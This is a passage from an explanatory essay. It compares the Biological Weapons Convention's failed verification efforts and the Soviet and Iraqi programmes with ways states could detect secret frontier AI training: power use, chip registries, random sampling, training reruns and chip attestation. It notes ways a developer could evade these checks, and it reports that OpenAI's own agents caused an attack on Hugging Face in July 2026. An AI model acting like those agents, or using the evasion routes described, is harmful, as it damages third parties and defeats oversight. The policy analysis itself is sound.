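| Routine access | None | Short visits to a random selection of declared sites | Regular inspections to account for the material |
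| Response to suspicion | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Investigation if the executive council voted for it | Special inspection, with disputes going to the agency's board |

The visits would have been much weaker than nuclear inspections because visitors would have had no material to count. They could have reported only that a laboratory's work seemed to fit its declaration.

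### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the protocol and that further changes to the text would not make it acceptable. George W. Bush had become president in January, and his administration had reviewed the draft that spring.

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could hide weapons work in a site it didn't declare, or clean up a declared one before the visitors arrived. A favourable report from the visitors might then give other countries false confidence. The American Defense Department had recently tested whether intelligence agencies would notice hidden work of this kind. In a project called Bacchus, its contractors bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small plant in Nevada that could have produced anthrax, though they used only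 harmless substitutes. The purchases apparently attracted no attention.

Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's European allies, replied that Mahley was applying the wrong standard. They argued that random visits would force a cheat to keep its weapons work at undeclared sites, where it would lose the cover of a legitimate business. They had never expected the visits to find every hidden laboratory. If intelligence pointed to one, other members could demand an investigation. Some critics added that the United States had pressed for weaker declarations and visits during the negotiations and was now complaining that the result was weak.

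The administration also said that visits would endanger American biodefence. Inspectors might learn which agents the country's vaccines and detectors could not deal with, and an enemy could use this to choose a weapon. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed Bacchus and another secret project, in which the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the project defensive because they needed to know how the bomb worked. Some arms control specialists thought it came close to breaching Article I, which bans weapons designed to deliver biological agents, whatever the reason for making them. Both sides could cite the disclosures, which showed that the United States had real secrets to protect and that its secrecy could make honest defensive work look like a violation.

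The last major concern was commercial. The American drug industry opposed routine visits because its companies had spent heavily on their production strains and methods. A stolen sample can be worth more than a stolen document because, like the weights of an AI model, it gives the thief a working copy. Supporters answered that hosts could refuse to give samples and could cover equipment, and that British officials had held practice inspections at commercial plants without exposing confidential information. This was a good reply on trade secrets, but it made Mahley's main objection harder to answer, because a cheat could use the same protections to hide violations.

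The administration was probably right that the protocol would have missed a small, careful programme. Its conclusion that the protocol was therefore not worth having is less convincing, because compulsory declarations and a right to request investigations that no single country could veto would have been a clear improvement on Articles V and VI. The United States instead proposed other measures, including national criminal laws and a stronger role for the Secretary-General in investigating attacks. These had some value against terrorists, but none would have let outsiders inspect a government's laboratories.

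Under the consensus rule, the American refusal ended the negotiations. On the final day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed abolishing the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the other members suspended the meeting for a year to prevent a complete collapse. Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) notes that several delegates had wanted to carry on without the United States, and could have done so if the group had not needed consensus. A protocol without the United States would have bound the countries that joined it, but would not have covered the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme.

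### An AI system that everyone can trust

Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group had 60 working days over four years. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the requirement that the group adopt its conclusions by consensus.

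On 23 September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, quickly endorsed the idea, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine.

Details were slow to follow. The commentary *a very thin gruel indeed*, published on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, observes that a serious proposal would normally come with concept notes, a working paper or an official's statement explaining it. On 15 December the State Department's head of arms control, Thomas DiNanno, presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Guthrie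 took DiNanno's presence as a sign of political interest, but reported in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) that many aspects remained unresolved.

An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that software could translate members' declarations and compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchases. It might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or that an institute was buying equipment for dangerous pathogens that its government had not mentioned. A human analyst would review the finding, and members could then raise it under Article V. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial using only declarations and public information.

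The trial would be cheap, and it might at least improve the declarations. But a system that relied on public information would have the most data on the countries that publish most. With two-thirds of declarations restricted, it would tend to flag open governments more often than secretive ones. Members would also have to agree on who ran it, and few of America's rivals would accept an accusation from a system that Washington controlled.

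False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose the software monitors 10,000 laboratories, five of which are secretly working on weapons. It correctly flags four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Analysts would receive about 104 warnings, of which 100 would be false. Inspectors could visit all 104 sites, but the BWC has none, so analysts could only ask the governments concerned, and a guilty government would have an explanation ready. The software's real accuracy would be hard to estimate, because there are so few confirmed weapons programmes to test it on.

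*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the ideas for using AI in verification "largely untested" and sometimes politically contentious. According to the study, nobody has yet used AI tools even for the treaty's routine reporting. AI could help inspectors decide where to look, but the BWC still has no inspectors.

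### The talks in 2026

The Working Group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, if possible. When its December session closed, it had agreed on about half of its draft report. The annual meeting of members opened the following Monday and closed the same day because Russia objected to the rules for observers, as it had in the previous two years. No delegation that spoke gave Russia's position explicit support, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block the meeting alone.

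Progress was faster in 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates had agreed on about 75 per cent of the text in February. By the end of August the share was 93.5 per cent, counting passages accepted only in informal talks. But members can withdraw their agreement to any passage if the whole report fails, and the remaining passages include some of the oldest disputes.

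Delegations disagree about whether verification must be legally binding. Some say only binding verification would be effective, while others would combine binding rules with voluntary ones. In August the United States again questioned the words "legally binding". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, says in Novosti's *Lavrov upozorio* that his country wants a binding protocol with effective verification. This position is easy for Russia to hold while American opposition makes a protocol unlikely. Russia also continues to accuse Western countries of violations. In TASS's *Russia’s Medvedev points to lack of transparency in NATO’s biolab network worldwide*, Dmitry Medvedev, a senior security official, claims that Western countries run more than 300 laboratories abroad in breach of the treaty.

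Members also disagree about what verifiers should check. The United States wants them to concentrate on Articles I and II, the promises not to have biological weapons and to destroy existing ones. Other countries want to include Article X, so that verification would also cover whether rich members share their technology. Guthrie thinks the related argument over sanctions and refused export licences was probably the hardest in August. An AI agreement that offered access to chips or models in exchange for restraint could lead to a similar dispute, with some members treating access as a right and others as a security risk.

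Guthrie reports that the great majority of delegations broadly support the draft, and that two, Iran and Russia, have objected to its general direction. The American delegation has also blocked particular passages. On the last day of the August session, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, because it would cover investigations of alleged use and has no equivalent of Article X to argue over.

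After August the Working Group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting on 14–16 December was due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference, which will take place in 2027. Members already agree that the conference should create a new group to discuss possible compliance and verification measures, but that group would not inspect anyone. The Working Group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has urged members to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some of the report's decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise those decisions may have to wait until the next review conference in 2032.

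## The secret Soviet programme and how it came to light

The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC and broke it from the day it took effect. It had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and its leaders approved a massive expansion of this work at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty. Leitenberg (2014) gives this chronology in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, which summarises the history he published with Raymond Zilinskas in 2012. For that history, they interviewed former officials and scientists and used papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee. Ludgate (2012) notes in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that earlier accounts had relied on very few primary sources, many of them flawed. Much of the story still depends on the memories of a few defectors.

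### A civilian organisation run by the army

By the late 1960s Soviet commanders had a large nuclear arsenal and were less interested in biological weapons. Smithson, who has visited 16 of the programme's former sites and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov with reviving their interest (*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, 2025). Ovchinnikov had powerful friends in the party and the army, and he argued that the latest biotechnology could produce better weapons. Military money could also help to rebuild his own field. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, had held back Soviet biology for decades.

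In 1973 the government created Biopreparat, which looked like an ordinary civilian producer of medicines. Many of its plants did make drugs and veterinary products, some for export. But the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which managed the army's own biological weapons work, funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. Civilian industry was therefore an important disguise for the Soviet violation. No private company took part, because the state owned every laboratory.

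Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which worked on weapons against crops and livestock. Many of her figures come from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. Leitenberg also counts 40 to 50 facilities, but his summary gives no staff total. Smithson's separate site counts for Biopreparat, the army, the Academy of Sciences and two civilian ministries add up to about 75, perhaps because they include institutes that only did supporting research.

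The secret could be kept among 65,000 people because most of them knew only a small part of it. New scientists usually thought they had taken ordinary research jobs, although their managers told them not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. The most trusted learned more in stages. At the second level of clearance they heard that their work would defend the country against American germ weapons, and they learned that it was offensive only at the third. The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched them constantly and let only a handful travel abroad. Anyone who objected had no free newspaper or independent court to turn to.

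The programme's design also left little for outsiders to see. According to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight of its plants were meant to begin mass production if a major war with the United States seemed likely. In peacetime they could stand idle or make harmless products.

### Why Soviet leaders thought cheating was worthwhile

Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost far less than other arms. The surprise was greater because the United States had destroyed its own stockpile in 1971 and 1972.

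Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971 and stopped the operation by the middle of that year.

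Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that this deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, in a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former officials and senior scientists, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since a false report might have enlarged one part of a programme that leaders wanted anyway. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Soviet intelligence also searched for a secret American programme for two decades without finding a site, so fear of American cheating is a poor explanation for why the Soviet programme lasted so long, though it may help to explain how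 it began.

The CIA had made the opposite mistake in 1969, when it judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable. This estimate informed Nixon's decision. Smithson calls it "far off the mark", yet by her own account Soviet commanders did think less of these weapons at the time. The CIA was probably fairly accurate about Soviet attitudes in 1969, but failed to foresee that advances in biology would change them.

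### Suspicions before 1979

Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was the Soviet programme's open-air test site. American analysts had been watching it since the 1950s. German wartime files identified the island as a place for testing germ weapons, and aerial photographs from 1957 were consistent with that. But in a 1965 study, American intelligence analysts declined to call it a test site because its layout did not match other proving grounds and an inhabited island lay only three miles away.

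When the BWC took effect in 1975, a Soviet diplomat declared that his country had no biological weapons. That September the *Boston Globe* reported that American officials suspected otherwise because satellite photographs showed unusual facilities. The photographs could not show what was being made inside, and the United States made no formal complaint.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of Moscow that foreigners could not visit freely. The first public report, published that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, described a major germ accident but gave few details. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American agencies interpreted the outbreak. The CIA knew of a suspicious military institute in the city but judged in October that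 it had too little evidence to blame illegal weapons. After more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the institute, Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city.

In March 1980 the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet government replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals. It refused to discuss the matter in detail, arguing that the treaty's duty to consult did not cover a domestic outbreak of disease. The United States had no right to send inspectors, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed a Security Council investigation.

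The meat story was plausible because anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before the revolution. The authorities acted as if they believed it, and local health workers spent months seizing and testing meat. One of them, later a senior regional health official, said they all understood the explanation to be "utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. KGB agents took the medical records from his office.

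The Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk a major part of its public case that Moscow was breaking the treaty. But it also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge scientists later found unsupported. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, admitted that American estimates of the Soviet programme in the 1980s never had much credibility because they "went beyond the evidence too many times".

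One influential doubter was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. The CIA asked him to review its evidence, which came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors, and he was not convinced. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time told Meselson he had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, which fitted the meat story. Meselson called their account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

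### How Meselson's team refuted the meat story

Meselson got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes what his team found on visits in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to use other sources. The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, which it was using to compensate their families. The team checked this list against gravestones, interviewed relatives and survivors, and studied notes that local pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies.

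The autopsies had already shown that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, so the team tried to find their source. They mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

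Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely during the rest of the month. People and animals began to fall ill two or three days later. From this evidence, Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the military facility on 2 April.

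The map also showed an error in the American account. People had continued to fall ill for about six weeks, which seemed too long for a single leak, so American analysts had assumed that a leak caused the early deaths and that contaminated meat caused the later ones. But animal experiments from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores could cause disease after many weeks, so a single release could explain all the cases.

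This evidence proved that there had been a leak and a cover-up, but not that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. The treaty allows defensive research, and Soviet officials said that the laboratory had been developing a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what work went on at the compound. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which a defensive laboratory might hold, whereas American weapons experts insisted that pounds had escaped, which would suggest production. When the study appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) reported only that it raised the possibility of a violation. By then, people who had worked in the programme had given much better evidence of one.

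The accident had not ended the programme either. The army stopped making anthrax in Sverdlovsk and replaced the lost capacity with a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

### Pasechnik and the private protests

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a huge biological weapons programme hidden inside Biopreparat, which Western officials had taken to be a civilian organisation. They had tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

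The British and American governments believed him, and in the spring of 1990 they jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed President Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen more times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew about it, although military officials often lied to him about details.

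Western governments made these protests in private. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and large cuts in other weapons, and they probably feared that a public accusation would help the hard-liners in Moscow who were threatening his position. But secrecy also spared him embarrassment before the treaty's other members.

To calm the British and American governments, the Politburo agreed to invite their experts to selected sites. According to Smithson, Gorbachev also gave instructions for weapons work to resume once the visitors had left. Teams from both countries toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Staff had memorised cover stories and removed whatever evidence they could carry, but the visitors still saw reinforced structures, chambers for testing explosions, and safety equipment far more elaborate than the work described to them required. They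 also concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the institutes' research on plague.

The visits support the conclusion the VEREX experts reached soon afterwards about the value of checking whether a laboratory matches its own description. But the visitors could not search wherever they liked or make the Soviet Union close anything.

### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's testimony

Boris Yeltsin, who became leader of an independent Russia at the end of 1991, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In January 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and promised to close it. The next month he told President George H. W. Bush that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In May he told a newspaper the same thing, adding that the KGB had admitted it. In September a deputy foreign minister acknowledged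 that offensive work had continued until March 1992.

Other Russian officials resisted. Senior officers had asked Alibek and other scientists for reports to help persuade Yeltsin to keep the programme. In its 1992 declaration to BWC members, Russia said the work had never produced anything of military importance, and its diplomats went back to blaming the outbreak on meat. As late as 1998, a Russian general said his computer analysis suggested sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

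Alibek defected to the United States later in 1992. He had seen far more of the programme than Pasechnik, and he described its plans, its organisation and its work on genetic engineering. His first American debriefers struggled to use this information. Smithson reports that they were more interested in counting stocks, and that a leading army scientist dismissed Alibek's account of altered microbes as "sheer fantasy". Officials took it more seriously after a veteran of the old American programme joined the sessions.

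The CIA and the Defense Department thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, though Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk were astonished by its capacity. He also described long-range missiles fitted to carry biological weapons. Smithson repeats this claim, but Leitenberg reports no evidence of such a warhead. He thinks the weapons could not have reached most of the United States and instead threatened Europe and China. Alibek is therefore a strong witness to the programme's existence and structure, on which others support him, but a weaker one on numbers and military plans.

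### The trilateral talks

By September 1992, further defectors had persuaded the American and British governments that the programme was still running. That month they got Russia to sign an agreement, the Trilateral Statement. According to a State Department announcement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia said it had already ended offensive research, closed its test site, and cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half and their research funding by 30 per cent. Because nobody could check what the remaining staff were doing, the agreement provided for visits, first to civilian sites and then to military ones, and for reciprocal access to sites in the West.

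Russian officials invited the two governments to tour the Leningrad institute immediately, but the governments asked for time to prepare, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). They went that November. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that experts had visited five sites, none of them military (Hansard, 1994). Five years later another minister put the number at four (Hansard, 1999). The public had little way to resolve the difference, because the agreement allowed the three governments to exchange information only in confidence, as a defence minister explained in another answer (Hansard, 1994). The other members of the BWC therefore could not judge the evidence for themselves.

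Visits to military sites never began. Russia demanded equal access, and in 1994 its officials inspected sites in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. This treated the two sides as equally suspect, although an American official had complained in 1992 that only Russia had a "20-year Soviet violation" to deal with. But Russia would probably not have agreed to one-sided inspections. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators ran the talks "into the ground" between 1993 and 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. A British minister had said it would be "premature" to assess Russia's remaining research before the process was complete (Hansard, 1993), but the three governments gave up in 1996 without completing it.

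Western funding achieved more than accusations did. American and European governments paid to convert former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work, which gave the governments' staff regular access to those sites. Leitenberg accepts that the converted sites went on to do legitimate research, and finds that almost none of the programme's weapons or expertise reached other countries. But the Defence Ministry did not need the money on those terms, and its three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. In 2025 the American government assessed that Russia was extensively modernising facilities inherited from the Soviet programme. This does not establish that Russia makes biological weapons today, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

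### Iraq after 1991

Iraq's programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one, but Western intelligence still missed its main plant before the Gulf War of 1991. Al Hakam, an isolated site in the desert, produced biological agents and filled weapons with them. Analysts did not recognise it because they were looking for fences, guard towers and air defences. Coalition aircraft destroyed a baby-milk factory that had no part in the programme, while Al Hakam survived the bombing.

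After the war Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons and disguised Al Hakam as a pesticide plant. Its scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. Some of the UN inspectors who arrived in 1991 suspected from their first visit that Iraq was lying but could not yet prove it.

Iraq could clean its laboratories and coach its scientists, but it could not alter the sales records of the foreign companies that had supplied it with growth medium. The inspectors obtained those records, compared them with the stocks Iraq could show, and found that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq claimed that its Health Ministry had ordered the medium for hospitals and that rioters had destroyed the missing part. But hospitals use growth medium in small packets, and much of this had come in large drums.

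Soon after Iraq's first admission in July 1995, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq could no longer be sure what the inspectors would learn about the things it was still lying about, and it soon admitted more. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

| | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, in Smithson's estimates | About 65,000 | About 500 |
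| Basis for the visits | Agreement with the host | Security Council order after a lost war |
| Access to military sites | None | Almost unrestricted |
| Time from first visit to admission | One year | Four years |
| What followed | Some sites converted, main military laboratories still closed | Main plant destroyed |

Russia admitted to the programme sooner because a new leader wanted better relations with the West. But other governments could get nothing more than that admission from its military, whereas Iraq had to let inspectors verify and destroy what it had admitted to.

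The inspectors' departure from Iraq in 1998 led to a different kind of error. In 2002 American intelligence stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological programme that was larger than before 1991. The claim that it used mobile laboratories came mainly from a single defector, codenamed Curveball. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, and investigators then found no active programme and no credible evidence of the mobile laboratories. Pasechnik and Curveball had both given detailed accounts. Pasechnik's was right, and visitors to Biopreparat could check much of it, but nobody adequately checked Curveball's false account before the war.

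### Whether inspectors would have prevented the cheating

Many people blame the Soviet violation on the treaty's lack of inspections, and the dates are consistent with this. The superpowers had agreed on a text without inspections by September 1971, so the leaders who approved the programme's expansion that winter knew nobody would check.

But the same treaty bound Britain, the United States and many others, and most of them did not build secret arsenals, as far as anyone knows. The lack of inspectors applied to every member, so it can't explain why one of them behaved so differently. The Soviet Union already had a weapons programme, generals who saw a use for it, ambitious scientists who benefited from the work and a police state able to hide it. The lack of inspectors made cheating less risky for a government that already wanted to do it.

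Soviet leaders would almost certainly have rejected inspectors, so the realistic alternative to the 1972 ban was no ban. They could then have expanded their programme without breaking a promise. Inspectors also do not always deter violations, as Iraq's secret nuclear programme of the 1980s showed.

Inspections could still have made a large difference after Sverdlovsk. Meselson's team used gravestones, interviews and weather records from the surrounding city to locate the source of the outbreak without examining Compound 19. If investigators had had a right to visit in 1980, they could probably have refuted the meat story more than a decade earlier. They might not have proved a violation, but the Soviet Union would have had to explain the leak, and American officials would not have had to rely on émigré rumours.

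Western intelligence overlooked or underestimated most of the Soviet programme for 15 years, and during the 1980s the American government couldn't prove what it suspected. After Pasechnik defected in 1989, the British and American governments knew enough to act, but they had no penalty that they were willing to impose on a nuclear-armed state whose leader they wanted to keep in power.

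## Whether a secret AI programme could be found

A Soviet germ-weapons plant could pass for a drug factory, but a frontier AI programme needs so many chips that it should be harder to disguise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how states could check one another's use of AI chips. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each government would declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for. Other governments would then have to establish that the declared work was real and permitted, that the declared clusters did nothing else on a large scale, and that there were no undeclared clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so the system would be only about as strong as that check.

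No such system exists, and AI today, like biology, has no international inspectors. A fair comparison has to cover both what outsiders can learn without permission and how much more inspectors could learn if governments admitted them.

### What outsiders could see

Advanced chips use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the building must get rid of. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). A developer would need about 79,000 H100s, drawing roughly 100 MW, to finish in six months the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run imagined earlier. That is enough power for some 80,000 American homes.

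A large AI data centre needs a substation and a large cooling plant, which satellites can photograph. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW. There are more now, but analysts could still examine them one by one. They could not do the same in biology, where many thousands of hospitals, universities and companies have rooms that could hold a weapons laboratory.

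This advantage shrinks with time for any fixed level of AI ability. The computation chips perform per unit of electricity is growing about 1.6-fold a year, so in three years the same amount of computing will need only a quarter of the power. If better algorithms also cut the computation required threefold a year, the 100 MW project would by then need less than 1 MW, about as much as a large office building. Satellites would still help find anyone trying to train the most advanced model.

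Photographs may also show underground construction without showing whether it is for a data centre. American analysts met a similar limit at Soviet test sites. A state may be able to generate its own power away from the public grid.

Records of chip sales are another way to look for a secret programme, but at present a poor one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Even the low end of the range means that official sales records miss a great many chips, and the range is too wide for outsiders to say how many.

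C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, used public documents to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. At the price those institutions paid, the shipments would contain about 440 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, since many probably run in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can see.

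Scientists can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer published research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar drop in publication would reveal less in AI because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

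The remaining ways to find a secret programme are spies, intercepted messages and insiders who talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence from human sources as highly feasible and says governments could have it in place within a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which suggests it finds the present ones inadequate.

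Nuclear inspectors also need informants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, although the IAEA had been inspecting the country's declared sites for decades. The agency then sent inspectors and found Iran in breach of its obligations. Defectors similarly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but no one had the right to follow up a tip about biological weapons, as American officials discovered after Sverdlovsk.

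### Counting the chips

An agreement could require a registry of every advanced chip, with its owner and location. Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory to the data centre and eventually to the scrapyard. New chips would be the easiest to register because few factories make them.

The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons offers a precedent for inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how each side stationed inspectors around the clock at certain sites belonging to the other, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned or limited item. A single AI chip is far smaller than a missile, but some of the newest leave the factory in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne.

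Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. Suppose a country registers a million chips and 1 per cent are not where it says. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Checking 300 would work almost as well for ten million chips if the same share were missing. Biological weapons inspectors have nothing similar to sample, though Iraq's growth medium came close.

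Random checks can reveal only that registered chips are missing from their listed locations. They can't detect chips that nobody registered, including those smuggled before the agreement began. Investigators would have to trace those through manufacturers' and dealers' records, which the smuggling figures show to be incomplete.

A count also goes out of date when inspections stop. Russia halted inspections under New START, the successor to START I, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could fully confirm that the other was doing so. A stock of AI chips can grow much faster than a stock of warheads, so a gap in inspections of a year or two would matter more.

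Nobody has built an international chip registry. Building one would take political agreement and a lot of paperwork, but most of the work would not depend on new science.

### What a permitted data centre is computing

Inspectors who find the chips must still work out what they are being used for. The racks in a declared data centre look the same whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Even the owner may not know everything its chips are doing. OpenAI, for example, took days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

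*Verification methods for international AI agreements* concludes that inspections could probably detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept some log of their activity. Researchers have proposed several ways to get such evidence.

One way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat part of it. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. The developer would declare the code and data it used between one copy and the next, and inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random. They would rerun the training from the earlier copy on chips they trusted, then compare the resulting weights with the later copy. If the two nearly matched, the declared run probably took place. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might construct a false history that passed this test, so inspectors would need further tests of the data and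 code.

To detect undeclared work, inspectors would have to account for all of the data centre's computing, because rerunning the declared work can't reveal whether the centre did anything else. Sensors could record each chip's power use, and inspectors could compare the total with what the declared work should have needed. Inspectors would ask for an explanation if the chips used too much power or the declared job took suspiciously long.

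These measurements would be imprecise. If they had an error of 5 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 could go unnoticed. That is within the "thousands" of chips that Baker and colleagues want a system to catch. In a year, 5,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at plants that handle material in bulk. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore uses cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as measurements. AI inspectors could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest putting cameras in data centres and checking a building's design during construction.

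Devices that sample the data passing between chips would give a more detailed picture than power readings. But capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Devices placed farther from the chips would capture less of it.

### Chips that report on themselves

The most precise method would be for each chip to keep a record that its owner could not alter. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a certificate for each job. The certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data. Developers have already released a limited version of such certificates.

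A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine their data in a program that both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. An inspector could run a secret test on a company's secret model, and only the result would leave the machine. Britain's AISI has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Governments refuse inspection because detecting violations means disclosing secrets, and this method could ease that trade-off. Biology has no good equivalent for protecting a company's production strains.

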